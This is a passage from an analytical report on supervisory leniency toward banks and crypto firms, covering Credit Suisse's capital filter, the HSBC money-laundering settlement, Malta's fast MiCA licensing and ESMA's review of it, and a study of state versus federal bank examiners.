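The government was often more lenient than FINMA. Switzerland was among the first countries to impose strict rules on banks too big to fail, but after about 2015 it became reluctant to move faster than other financial centres because it worried about its big banks' competitiveness. The government made concessions to the banks although FINMA and the central bank disagreed. It was also slow to create a public liquidity backstop, a state guarantee that would let the central bank lend large sums to a failing bank. An international recommendation for one dated from 2016, and FINMA and the central bank had been asking for it since 2018 at the latest, but the government did not decide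 on its main features until 2022.

On the first two of the four questions, FINMA knew about the bank's weaknesses and the size of the filter, and it had some tools that it did not use. Whether it would have been stricter with another bank is harder to judge, because only UBS was comparable. The central bank's objection at least shows that another Swiss authority favoured a stricter course in 2017. FINMA's motive remains uncertain. Its own account suggests that it gave up some strictness to get rid of a worse rule, rather than to shield a champion, though Credit Suisse benefited either way.

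Financial stability became a stronger reason for leniency over time. FINMA could have withdrawn the filter fairly safely in 2019. By the autumn of 2022, withdrawing it would have revealed a capital ratio of about 5% at a bank that was already losing deposits, and could have set off the collapse the authorities were trying to avoid. The committee found that the filter had limited the authorities' options at that point.

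### The case against HSBC

HSBC's American subsidiary gave Mexico its lowest risk rating for money laundering from at least 2006 to 2009, and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican subsidiary. Drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the American subsidiary. Separately, HSBC companies removed or disguised the names of customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under American sanctions, which let about $660 million in prohibited payments pass through the United States.

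On 11 December 2012 HSBC admitted to the violations and agreed to pay about $1.92 billion. The US Justice Department filed criminal charges but agreed not to pursue them if HSBC complied with a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. The department prosecuted none of the bank's executives or employees.

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a House Financial Services Committee staff report, is the main source on how British officials intervened. Republican staff wrote it about a Democratic administration, and the full committee did not officially adopt it. It relies on Treasury emails because the Justice Department had not handed over its own records, but the emails are detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of events.

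### London's approaches

Britain's FSA, which had been Landsbanki's host supervisor in 2008, was HSBC's home supervisor. Its officials joined the American agencies' conference calls about HSBC. In a call on 4 September 2012, the head of the Justice Department's money-laundering section said the department was considering asking the bank to plead guilty. The possible guilty plea and penalties that could approach $2 billion alarmed the FSA's representatives.

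Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and sent a copy to Timothy Geithner, the US Treasury secretary. He suggested that the Americans were demanding more from British banks than from comparable American ones, and warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial trouble, especially in Europe and Asia.

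When the agencies spoke again on 11 September, the Justice Department was still strongly considering a prosecution, but its leaders wanted to understand the consequences first. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks in the United States, said a guilty plea would require it to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American licence. The FSA said even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. It asked for urgent talks with senior Justice Department officials, and the department offered a call with Lanny Breuer, the head of its criminal division. According to a Treasury lawyer's email, the FSA did not argue specifically against a prosecution. It wanted the agencies to prepare contingency plans before any guilty plea.

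The prosecutors then stopped joining the agencies' calls for several weeks. On 7 November Eric Holder, the attorney general, met HSBC's executives and offered them a deferred prosecution agreement. He described the offer as take-it-or-leave-it and wanted the agreement ready within a week, but HSBC negotiated for another month and obtained changes, including a weaker clause on executives' bonuses.

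### How much the British intervention mattered

The Republican staff concluded that Holder and other leaders had overruled their own money-laundering section because they feared how a prosecution would affect the financial system. They also concluded that the FSA's involvement "appears to have" hampered the American investigations and influenced the decision not to prosecute.

The sequence supports the first conclusion better than the second. Osborne wrote to two officials who do not decide on prosecutions, and the Treasury emails do not show how much weight Holder gave the letter. The OCC, an American agency, itself raised the threat to HSBC's licence. Mary Kreiner Ramirez, a former federal prosecutor, took a stronger view in Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department*, saying that Holder had apparently paid more attention to the FSA than to American agencies. But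 the Treasury had declined to give an opinion. David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, testified in March 2013 that the Justice Department had asked about the effects of a criminal case and that the Treasury had been unable to offer a meaningful assessment.

The prosecutors' public explanations changed. Days before the settlement, Breuer said that a responsible prosecutor should ask regulators and experts whether a case might harm innocent employees and firms. On 6 March 2013 Holder told senators that the size of some banks made it difficult to prosecute them when a charge might damage the national or even the world economy. After heavy criticism, he told a House committee on 15 May that people had misconstrued his remarks. "Banks are not too big to jail", he said, and the department would bring any case it could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. A week later Mythili Raman, by then acting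 head of the criminal division, testified that such side effects were never the deciding factor. Her testimony is difficult to reconcile with the emails, since HSBC had admitted the facts and the department's specialists had recommended seeking a guilty plea.

Britain's FSA knew the details of the HSBC case but could not stop a prosecution, so its influence depended on persuasion. There is some evidence of partiality. In 2008 the FSA demanded that Landsbanki shrink its deposits despite Iceland's warnings, but in 2012 it warned the Americans about the dangers of being firm with a British bank. The cases differ, because HSBC was solvent and a criminal conviction is a different measure from a cap on deposits. The FSA also does not seem to have opposed all punishment, since in August 2012 the Federal Reserve was hoping to join it in a coordinated order and fine against HSBC.

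According to a briefing for Geithner, Daniel Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor, complained that the FSA was taking a light touch on enforcement "at industry's request". This is the only direct suggestion in the staff's account that banks had asked for the leniency. It is one official's opinion, relayed by others, and falls short of the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss would require.

### When stability is a good reason

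The FSA's warning may have been genuine. HSBC depended on dollar payments, and many of the places where it operated tied their currencies to the dollar, as The Independent explained. Losing its American licence could have harmed customers and banks that had nothing to do with the crimes. American prosecutors, who had no national champion to protect, apparently found the argument convincing too.

However, they do not seem to have tested it thoroughly. The Treasury later told Congress that it had found no analysis of its own on the effects of prosecuting large banks. The home supervisor was a natural source of information about HSBC, but it had a stake in the bank, so an authority that hears such a warning needs an independent estimate.

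Leniency for the sake of stability should also go no further than the danger requires. The fear of contagion might justify avoiding a conviction that put HSBC's licence at risk. It did not justify Britain's complaint that the penalties were excessive, because one analyst put the final settlement at about five weeks of HSBC's income. It also does not explain why no one at the bank was charged. *Too big to fail, too big to jail*, an academic paper on the settlement, points out that systemic risk comes from institutions, not individuals. Prosecutors may have lacked evidence against particular people, but that reason is unrelated to stability.

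The two concessions also had different terms. HSBC's agreement lasted five years, included an admission of wrongdoing, and allowed the Justice Department to prosecute if the bank broke it. The Swiss filter had disclosure rules and outside checks but no end date or ceiling, and it did not require Credit Suisse to build up the missing capital by a set date. Forbearance is easier to defend when it gives a bank time to fix a problem and the supervisor can enforce the fix.

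Authorities can also do much to reduce the danger of acting firmly. The OCC could have worked out in advance how to keep HSBC's American business open after a guilty plea, which is close to what the FSA asked for. Swiss authorities had no permanent backstop when Credit Suisse's clients began to leave. If a government has put off preparing for a bank's failure, the danger to stability is real, but the government is partly responsible for it. Accepting that danger as an excuse each time gives governments less reason to prepare.

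### Making UBS hold more capital

The takeover left Switzerland with one global bank, UBS, which is far larger relative to the Swiss economy than other global banks are relative to theirs. The government now wants UBS's parent company to hold more capital against its foreign subsidiaries. If capital covers the whole value of a subsidiary, a loss of 10 million francs there reduces both the parent's capital and its requirement by 10 million, so the parent comes no closer to its minimum. If capital covers only 60%, the requirement falls by 6 million, and the parent's margin above its minimum shrinks by 4 million.

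Current rules require backing of about 60%, part of which can be Additional Tier 1 bonds, debt designed to absorb losses, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Швейцарські законодавці підтримали дещо м'якший план посилення вимог до капіталу UBS*. The government's 2025 draft would have required UBS to find another $26 billion. A softer version in April 2026 cut that to about $20 billion but still required full backing with common equity, the strongest form of capital. UBS argued that the reform would make it less competitive, and media reports suggested it was considering moving its headquarters abroad.

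On 23 September 2026 the Swiss upper house voted 29 to 16 for 90% backing with common equity, according to Anews' *Swiss upper house backs tougher capital requirements for UBS* (2026). UBS put the cost at about $16 billion and said the decision did not address the causes of Credit Suisse's collapse. It had supported an alternative that would have let it use more bonds. The lower house's economic committee also supported 90% in November, according to finews.com's *Lex UBS* (2026). Parliament is not expected to make a final decision before 2027.

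## Malta's crypto licences and the European passport

In January 2025 the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had a freer choice than FINMA and the American prosecutors, who were dealing with banks whose failure could have spread to others. Crypto exchanges wanted licences to serve the European Union, and the MFSA could refuse them or make them wait without setting off a panic. Of the decisions in these cases, the MFSA's licensing decision is the closest to approving an AI model before release. Six months later ESMA, the EU agency that had reviewed BaFin's work on Wirecard, concluded that the MFSA had licensed one firm too early.

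### One licence for 27 countries

The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied since 30 December 2024 to firms that exchange, trade or hold crypto-assets for customers. They need a licence from one member state's authority, which is supposed to check their business plan, managers, computer systems and anti-money-laundering controls.

The licence includes a passport that lets the firm serve other European countries. The firm tells its home supervisor which countries it wants to serve, and the home supervisor has ten working days to forward the notice. The firm has to wait at most 15 days after filing before it can start. Host supervisors receive the notice, but their approval is not needed. A host that suspects a breach must first take it to the home supervisor, and can restrict the firm only if the problem continues. Christopher Buttigieg, the MFSA's head of supervision, told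 BusinessNow.mt that these notices depend on a "delicate trust between supervisors".

Firms already operating under national rules could continue without a MiCA licence for up to 18 months, until mid-2026, though each country could shorten that period, according to Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations ESMA recommendations in peer review report*. National permission did not include a passport, so an exchange with an early MiCA licence could expand across Europe while its rivals were confined to the countries that had admitted them. Applicants therefore had much to gain from a quick decision.

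### What a small state gains

The passport also gives small countries a reason to want such firms. Malta has a little over half a million people, so if an exchange's customers were spread evenly across the EU, about one in 800 would live there. Malta would get the licence fees, the taxes and most of the jobs, but if the exchange failed, nearly all the losses would fall on people elsewhere. Germany has almost a fifth of the EU's population, so it would bear far more of the harm if it were the home country.

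Malta has openly pursued crypto business. According to Buttigieg, the government decided in 2017 to make the technology behind crypto-assets another pillar of the economy. The MFSA's board advised it to regulate the sector because international bodies were worried about fraud and money laundering, and Malta had a law within a year. When licensing under that law began in 2020, more than 180 companies had registered, and only 13 obtained a licence. These are the MFSA's own figures and do not show why the others dropped out, but they are hard to reconcile with an authority that approved everyone. The MFSA's staff has grown from 230 in 2018 to 550.

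The MFSA granted its first MiCA licences to the exchanges OKX and Crypto.com on 27 January 2025, four weeks after the new rules took effect. By mid-2025 Malta had issued five, according to the crypto news site CoinGeek, behind only Germany with 12 and the Netherlands with 11. In June, Reuters quoted a senior regulatory official who wondered how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many firms so quickly and still examine them properly.

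### What ESMA found

ESMA's board, which consists mainly of the heads of national authorities, had already decided in April to review how the MFSA had licensed and begun to supervise one firm. Staff from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national authorities carried out the review. ESMA published a summary on 10 July 2025 and did not name the firm.

| Area | Grade | Main observations |
|---|---|---|
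| Supervisory set-up and resources | Fully meets expectations | Enough staff, with good knowledge of the sector |
| Licensing | Partially meets expectations | Material issues still open when the MFSA granted the licence |
| Supervision and use of powers | Largely meets expectations | Response to later events "largely appropriate and proportionate" |

The grades partly address the point made by the official quoted by Reuters. The reviewers thought the MFSA should have taken more time and been more thorough with this applicant, but they did not think it lacked the people to do the work.

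The open issues concerned the firm's business plan, conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems and anti-money-laundering controls. LiquidityFinder's *ESMA Peer Review Finds Malta's MFSA Rushed Crypto Firm Authorisation Under MiCA* adds that the MFSA had not adequately assessed the firm's growth plans, how it took on clients or how it held their assets. Digital Money Box's *EU Watchdog Flags Malta’s Fast-Track Crypto Licensing Process* also reports older problems, including unfinished fixes from earlier enforcement cases and supervisory matters that were still pending. The MFSA must have known about at least some of these, since an authority usually keeps track of its own open cases.

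Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation allowing cryptocurrency firms* reported that the reviewers could not explain why the MFSA had not made the firm fix its main deficiencies before licensing it. An applicant has a strong reason to comply quickly, because it cannot use the passport until it does. Once the firm has its licence, the supervisor must rely on orders and fines, or threaten a withdrawal that would disrupt customers in many countries.

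*Europe's Financial Watchdog Probes Malta Over Fast-Track MiCA Authorizations*, a CoinDesk report on the review, mentioned that the crypto exchange OKX had won preliminary approval in Malta at the start of the year. In April 2025 Malta's Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit, which the European Banking Authority had faulted over Pilatus Bank, fined OKX's European company about $1.2 million for failing to guard against money laundering in 2023. The company had received its MiCA licence less than three months earlier, so one Maltese authority was still dealing with its past failures after another had licensed it. The fine does not show that OKX was the firm ESMA examined.

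### The MFSA's reply

The MFSA welcomed the review, announcing that "overall" it was largely meeting expectations and that this supported Malta's position as a "leading jurisdiction" (MFSA, 2025). The statement did not mention the lower grade for licensing. The MFSA's chief executive, Kenneth Farrugia, hoped the review would give further confidence to firms considering a licence in Malta. The MFSA also reported more than 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties across all the sectors it supervises. The penalties averaged roughly €7,000 per action, though some actions carried no fine, and the MFSA said it preferred to make firms correct their faults.

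Buttigieg acknowledged the "partially" grade and said that the MFSA had given itself until the end of September 2025 to carry out all the recommendations, and that its internal auditors would check that it had. He expected the changes to make Malta stronger "both in attracting companies and in carrying out day-to-day supervision". A supervisor that counts attracting firms as a success has a conflict of interest, even if it supervises them well.

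*ESMA supports MFSA's MiCA approach*, by the Maltese law firm Mamo TCV, defends the speed of the decision on the grounds that the MFSA had supervised crypto firms since 2018 under rules similar to MiCA and already knew the applicant well. Law firms that advise applicants have an interest in Malta's reputation, but this is a reasonable explanation for the speed. It does not explain why the MFSA granted the licence with known problems outstanding, because familiarity with a firm should make those problems easier to see.

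### A review before anything went wrong

The inquiries into Landsbanki, Wirecard and Danske began only after the harm was done, but ESMA's board ordered the Maltese review less than three months after the first licences, when nobody had reported customer losses at the firm.

Because the review started early, it avoided the problem of hindsight that had troubled both ESMA's reviewers in 2020 and the supervisors who voted on Danske. With no collapse to reason back from, the reviewers had to judge the file as the MFSA had seen it. The MFSA could also still make the firm fix any gaps. The disadvantage is that there is no outcome to test the judgement against. The firm might have fixed everything within a few months, or one of the gaps might have caused a later failure.

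The review still came after the firm was already licensed to serve customers throughout the EU. ESMA could only make recommendations and could not suspend the licence while the MFSA acted on them.

The reviewers' incentives also differed from those in the Danske vote. The supervisors who cleared their Danish and Estonian colleagues had reason to fear setting a precedent. In the Maltese case, other national authorities had less to lose by being strict, because Malta had let firms into their markets and some of them were competing with Malta for the same applicants. The low grade therefore does not prove that peer review has become tougher in general. However, the committee also gave Malta full marks for resources, which it would probably not have done if it had wanted to embarrass Malta.

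### Attracting firms and protecting them

Leniency towards a national champion usually comes late, when the firm is in trouble, and it favours a domestic firm over foreign ones. A government that competes for licensees wants firms that could just as easily go elsewhere, so it has to offer foreign firms something at the start, such as faster licensing or fewer conditions.

The Maltese evidence fits competition to attract firms much better than protection of a national champion. There is no sign that Malta was defending an established Maltese firm. OKX was founded in China, Crypto.com is based in Singapore, and Bitpanda, which also obtained a Maltese licence, comes from Vienna. The government had said it wanted the industry, the supervisor advertised its experience to future applicants, and the weakness ESMA found was in the licensing decision. Malta's motives could change if one of these exchanges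 grew into a large employer that it was afraid to lose.

States can compete for firms without lowering standards, for instance by offering expert staff who answer questions promptly, which is how the MFSA describes its own appeal. Competition becomes dangerous when combined with a passport. If France turns an applicant away and Malta accepts it, the firm can still serve French customers, and France loses the fees without protecting those customers. Strict authorities then have less reason to stay strict. Because applicants choose where to apply, one lenient authority can weaken protection across the EU even if the other 26 are careful.

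It is unknown whether the MFSA was more lenient than other authorities. ESMA examined one licence from one authority, and nobody has published a similar examination of the German or Dutch licences. ESMA also addressed recommendations to every national authority. A direct test would need firms that applied in several countries with the same file, or reviewers who graded licences without knowing which authority had granted them. The published findings show that the MFSA knew of some problems and could have delayed the licence, but they contain no evidence about its motive.

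### The call for a central supervisor

On 15 September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian market supervisors called for ESMA to directly supervise the largest crypto firms. According to Agence Europe's *Crypto-assets*, Italy's Consob complained that the first months of MiCA had revealed "major differences" in how national authorities supervised the market. The three also wanted independent cybersecurity audits before a firm received or renewed its licence, tighter rules on sending customers' orders to platforms outside the EU, and a single place to file the documents that describe new tokens.

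The head of the French authority, Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, went further, saying that France could refuse to recognise some licences from other countries, according to *France, Italy and Austria Urge ESMA Oversight of Major Crypto Firms* from the news digest Particle.news. MiCA gives a host country no general right to do this, so the threat was legally doubtful. The three authorities were trying to protect their own residents, but they also stood to lose applicants to quicker rivals. Their joint statement mentioned both investor protection and the competitiveness of European firms.

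On 4 December 2025, the European Commission proposed more than they had asked for. ESMA would supervise every licensed crypto-asset service provider, large or small. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025) describes one exception, for banks and other firms that offer crypto services without a separate MiCA licence. These firms would stay with their national supervisors unless crypto became their main activity.

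The Commission also wanted to give ESMA more power where firms remained under national supervision. Bird & Bird's *European Commission introduces Market Integration and Supervision Package* reports that ESMA would be able to require national authorities to seek its opinion, to demand corrections after serious supervisory failings, and to suspend a firm's right to work across borders if the firm had seriously broken EU law. The power to suspend would only partly have addressed the gap in the Maltese case, because unresolved issues in an application are not necessarily a serious breach of EU law.

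### What the governments accepted

The proposal was part of a larger package that also covered stock exchanges, clearing houses and investment funds, and it met broad resistance. Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026) lists Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland and Sweden as wanting safeguards for national supervisors. Small states with an interest in attracting financial firms were prominent among them, but Italy has one of the EU's largest economies. Yet the Italian and Austrian supervisors had asked for central supervision of big crypto firms a year earlier. Because the package covered so much, a government's place on the list does not show that it objected to the crypto rules.

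Italy's finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, argued that supervision should move to the EU only where this added real value, and that the quality of supervision would depend on national authorities' knowledge of local markets. This is a good argument for a regional stock exchange but a weaker one for an online exchange with customers across the continent, because the home authority knows the firm but has no special knowledge of the customers at risk.

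On 9 October 2026 the finance ministers agreed on a compromise, with Belgium abstaining. Only the most significant cross-border crypto firms would move to ESMA supervision immediately. Financial services commissioner Maria Luís Albuquerque said that the Commission "deeply regrets this compromise", and European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde shared the concerns about its scope and governance.

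Much will depend on how the final law measures significance. An exchange that is large worldwide may have few European customers when it applies for a licence. A national authority could therefore still grant its first licence, and ESMA would take over only after the exchange had grown in Europe.

The compromise also divides power inside ESMA between two boards. According to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, a new executive board, made up of a chair and five independent members, would make decisions about the firms ESMA supervises directly. The heads of the national authorities would keep a separate board for regulation, strategy and the budget. Eunews reports that this second board would also decide on measures addressed to national supervisors, including those over breaches of EU law, after hearing the executive board's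 recommendations. In a case like Danske's, the accused authorities' colleagues would therefore still vote on the outcome.

None of this is law yet, because the ministers have agreed only a negotiating position and at the end of October the European Parliament had still to settle its own. Some want to use the Parliament's text to give ESMA a duty to promote competitiveness, though Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Competitiveness mandate for Esma faces uphill battle*, expects that to be difficult. Such a duty would give ESMA a milder form of the motive that critics suspect in Malta. On 3 November a group of market operators led by Euronext, which runs several European stock exchanges, criticised the ministers for conceding too much and asked for a transition of no more than a year, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *Euronext-led industry group urges stronger ESMA powers in EU supervision reform*.

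Older crypto firms could operate without a MiCA licence until 1 July 2026. National authorities have therefore already decided which of them to admit, and ESMA will inherit those decisions if it takes over supervision of the largest firms.

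## American banks examined in turn by state and federal supervisors

Under American law, state and federal examiners take turns rating several thousand small banks, which allows the comparison that was missing in Malta. Agarwal and colleagues compared the state and federal ratings of the same bank.

A state supervisor is in a similar position to the home supervisors of Landsbanki or Danske. The bank's jobs and loans are mostly in the state, but if it fails, a national insurance fund repays the savers.

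### One bank, two examiners

An American bank can get its charter, or licence, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. State-chartered banks made up about 80% of American commercial banks between 1996 and 2010 but held only 38% of the assets.

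Examiners end each regular on-site visit by giving the bank a CAMELS rating, named for the six things they score: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each from 1 (best) to 5 and give an overall rating on the same scale. An overall 1 or 2 means few concerns, and a 4 or 5 puts the bank on the FDIC's list of problem banks. A poor rating can raise the bank's insurance premium, block a merger or keep it out of government programmes.

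In the Riegle Act of 1994, Congress allowed federal agencies to accept a state's examination in place of their own, mainly to cut paperwork. State and federal examiners have since taken turns examining most state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination take part.

The rotation matters because banks otherwise choose their supervisors. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to a different federal supervisor in 2007 after its previous supervisors became more critical. If weak banks seek out lenient supervisors, a simple comparison of ratings can't separate the examiners' habits from the banks' condition. Across all American banks, the Federal Reserve's ratings were 0.19 points worse than the states' in a simple comparison. Comparing each bank only with itself cut the gap to 0.10.

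Under the rotation, a fixed schedule determines whether state or federal examiners visit a bank. A bank in a bad year is as likely to be examined by one as by the other, so a lasting difference between state and federal ratings must come from the examiners. The banks were also similar at the start. In early 1996, those due to begin with the FDIC had an average rating of 1.54, and those due to begin with their state had 1.55.

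### The regression

The basic equation is

rating(i, t) = β × federal(i, t) + a(i) + q(t) + error(i, t)

Here rating(i, t) is the rating of bank i in quarter t, and federal(i, t) is 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if the state did. The constant a(i) accounts for everything about bank i that never changes, and the constant q(t) accounts for whatever affected all banks at once in quarter t, such as a recession. The coefficient β is then the average difference between a federal and a state rating of the same bank.

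Suppose a bank gets a 2 in both of its federal examinations, and a 2 and a 1 in its state examinations. Its federal average is 2 and its state average is 1.5, a gap of half a point. In effect, the regression averages such gaps over all the banks.

In the paper's April 2013 version, which covered 6,626 banks and about 45,000 examinations, β was 0.095 (standard error 0.011). Higher ratings are worse, so federal examiners were stricter. Because ratings move in whole points, the gap is equivalent to a federal rating one point worse in roughly one examination out of ten. It is about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating over time. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC were almost equally strict, so federal strictness probably doesn't come only from the FDIC's having to pay when a bank fails.

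The gap appeared in all six components. It was widest for management (0.119), where examiners rely most on judgement, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057).

### Downgrades, upgrades and the banks' own figures

When a rating changed, the direction depended heavily on who had done the examining.

| Change in overall rating, 1996–2010 | By federal examiners | By state examiners | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
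| Downgrades | 3,665 | 2,281 | 62% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 | 844 | 69% |
| Upgrades | 1,332 | 1,619 | 45% |

Agarwal and colleagues write in their published abstract that federal examiners downgrade banks almost twice as often as state examiners do. The counts in the 2013 version give a ratio of 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for serious ones.

State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades. For banks that began with a federal examination, the average rating worsened by about 0.07 points at that examination and improved by about 0.05 at the state examination that followed. This is hard to reconcile with a sensible division of labour in which states do quick checks between thorough federal examinations, because a quick check would not change the findings of a thorough one.

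Banks also reported more overdue loans, more capital and lower profits in the quarters after a federal examination than after a state one. The changes were small; non-performing loans, for instance, rose by about 0.04 percentage points, against an average of 1.16% of all loans. Because a loan book is unlikely to deteriorate just when a federal examiner arrives, banks were probably admitting to losses they already had. Expenses, profits and bad loans began to shift up to two quarters before a federal examination, which suggests that some banks adjusted their books in advance. Loan growth did not change measurably.

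### Leniency and failure

Agarwal and colleagues found that the federal-state gap was wider in states with worse banking outcomes. It was about 40% wider where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. It was also wider where banks repaid less of the bailout money they received in the financial crisis, and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at steeper discounts. For individual banks, a one-standard-deviation wider gap in the past raised the chance of later becoming a problem bank by about 40%.

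The calendar determined which examiners visited a bank, but lenient supervisors were not distributed among states at random, so these links are correlations. A deep local recession could cause both bank failures and softer state ratings. A problem bank is also defined as one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, so if federal examiners are harsher with a particular bank, they may be more likely to put it in that category later, whatever its true condition. The economists controlled for the bank's past ratings, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They conceded that the best number of problem banks is not zero, since an economy needs some risk-taking.

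A separate comparison provides some evidence that the rotation itself weakened supervision. Before the rotation began, state-chartered banks faced federal examiners in every round of exams. In the two years after it began, their ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to similar banks supervised only by federal regulators, and their reported bad loans fell.

### Why state examiners were softer

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap by looking at the circumstances in which it widened or narrowed. The explanations were that state officials cared more about the local economy, that they lacked money or skill, and that banks had captured or corrupted them.

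| If this is one standard deviation higher | The federal-state gap is | Explanation it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Local unemployment | about 50% wider | Local economy |
| Local house price growth | about 20% narrower | Local economy |
| Share of state examiners who later found jobs in finance | about 25% narrower | Skill, or the revolving door |
| Share of the state's budget spent on training | about 10% narrower | Resources |
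| Size of the bank | about 30% wider | All three |

The local economy had the largest effect. State examiners became more lenient when local banks were most likely to be in trouble, perhaps because a tough rating could reduce lending and jobs in the area. This leniency may sometimes do good, but it also delays action when delay does the most harm. Banks need not ask for it, so it would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

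The evidence on resources is weaker. The results for training and examiners' experience were only marginally significant, and neither a department's budget nor its number of examiners per bank made a consistent difference.

The economists measured corruption by the rate at which federal courts convicted officials in each state, a ranking of states' integrity laws, and a score for the quality of state institutions. None of these explained the gap. But these measures describe a whole state, and would miss a banking department that had grown too close to its banks in an otherwise clean administration.

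The study's finding on bank size is its closest parallel to national champions. State examiners were especially lenient with the larger banks they supervised, which employ more people, pay more in fees, are harder to understand and can more easily threaten to switch to another supervisor. The data do not show which of these features explains the leniency.

### How capture dropped out of the explanation

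In the first version of the paper, from January 2012, Agarwal and colleagues gave a different explanation, naming regulatory capture in the abstract as one reason for the gap. Most states pay for supervision with fees that rise with a bank's assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations, so a state that annoyed a large bank could lose the bank and its fees. The gap was wider for banks in the top quarter by size, which the economists called suggestive evidence. They also found that states with more experienced examiners were more lenient, and suggested that long-serving officials might be thinking of jobs in the industry.

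By 2013 the finding on experience had reversed, and greater examiner experience was associated with a narrower gap. The 2012 test had split states into those above and below the median, while the later one used the full range of values and included several features of each department together. The 2013 version also added tests on unemployment, house prices and corruption. The effect of bank size remained, but the economists now accepted that it fitted the other explanations equally well.

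A result that changes sign when the method changes is weak evidence for any claim about motive, including the claim that experience makes examiners stricter. The difference in downgrades is much more reliable because it appeared in both versions at similar strength. The pattern of upgrades is less reliable, since the FDIC accounted for 58% of upgrades at the banks it shared with the states in 2012 but 46% in 2013.

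### The states' reply

In a March 2012 letter, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors objected that the working paper opened with the collapse of Washington Mutual, which no state had supervised (CSBS 2012). The objection is correct, but the example does not affect the paper's data.

Its main complaint was that the economists misunderstood how examinations work. State and federal examiners share information, often visit together and, in joint examinations, agree on the rating, whichever agency leads. Esther George, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, made the same point, as Rehm reported in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. But this cooperation should make the two sides' ratings more alike, so if a gap remains, the examiners' independent views probably differ by more. Leaving out the larger banks, where joint examinations are common, also did not change the results.

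California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, told Rehm that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between examinations. Amit Seru, one of the four economists, replied that this could not explain why the difference ran in one direction for 15 years. Haraf also saw bias, because two of the four economists worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the supervisors under study. Seru said that the Federal Reserve had not influenced the paper and that the research needed insiders because the Federal Reserve's ratings data were confidential. That confidentiality is a limitation, because outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis.

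CSBS's strongest objection was to the assumption that a harsher rating must be the correct one. Examiners exercise judgement, and a local official may know why a bank that looks weak on paper is sound. CSBS also complained in its letter that the paper offered no evidence for capture. Seru admitted to Rehm that the evidence on fees was inconclusive, and the published version found no support for it.

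The letter also pointed out that federal supervisors had given the largest banks extraordinary help in the financial crisis and had never classed any of those rescued as a problem bank. In November 2008, when Citigroup's national banks were close to running out of cash, their federal supervisor still rated their liquidity at 3, a rating that FDIC chairman Sheila Bair challenged. Federal examiners may therefore be strict only compared with state officials and only toward small banks, and may act more like home supervisors when a bank matters to the whole country.

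### The revolving door

Bair has called for a lifetime ban on regulators taking jobs at firms they have regulated, according to PBS. The rotation study gives little support to the worry that the prospect of such jobs makes regulators lenient, since states whose examiners more often moved into finance were, if anything, less lenient. The economists took these moves as a sign of skilled staff. They counted the moves state by state, using CVs from a networking website, so they could not check whether an individual examiner went easy on a future employer.

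Three of the four economists, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, then studied regulators' careers. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) used the CVs of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators and found that more people moved both into and out of regulation when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded lenient officials with jobs, departures should peak when enforcement is weak. The pattern fits better with the idea that banks hire people for their knowledge of the rules, which is most useful when regulators are enforcing them. Officials would then have a reason to favour complicated rules rather than weak ones.

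This evidence covers flows of people between banks and regulators, and it cannot rule out individual favours. Cochrane (2014), an economist, welcomed the data on his blog but remarked that the paper barely addressed political economy. A ban on such moves would also have drawbacks. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who entered regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, against 64% of the 2008 entrants, and that the best educated left soonest.

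### Newer work and the limits of the study

Later researchers have used the rotation more than they have retested it. Slides from Columbia SIPA (2026) discuss two newer papers, one of which uses the switch between state and federal examiners to measure how supervision affects banks. The slides treat federal examiners' greater strictness as established. They also note that the rotation stops for troubled banks, so the comparison leaves out the banks that supervisors are most tempted to spare. Landsbanki's supervisors were dealing with a bank at that stage in the summer of 2008.

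Strict examiners are not necessarily accurate. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that tougher examiners led banks to raise capital and cut lending for years, a drawback that the rotation study had not detected. Examiners' ratings predicted a bank's decline better than a simple model using only hard data, but too much discretion added disagreement without improving the predictions. The paper recommends a moderate limit on how much weight examiners may give to subjective components. Karen Petrou, a financial policy analyst, has suggested benchmarks for governance, such as executive pay and the make-up of the board, according to Campbell's *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate*.

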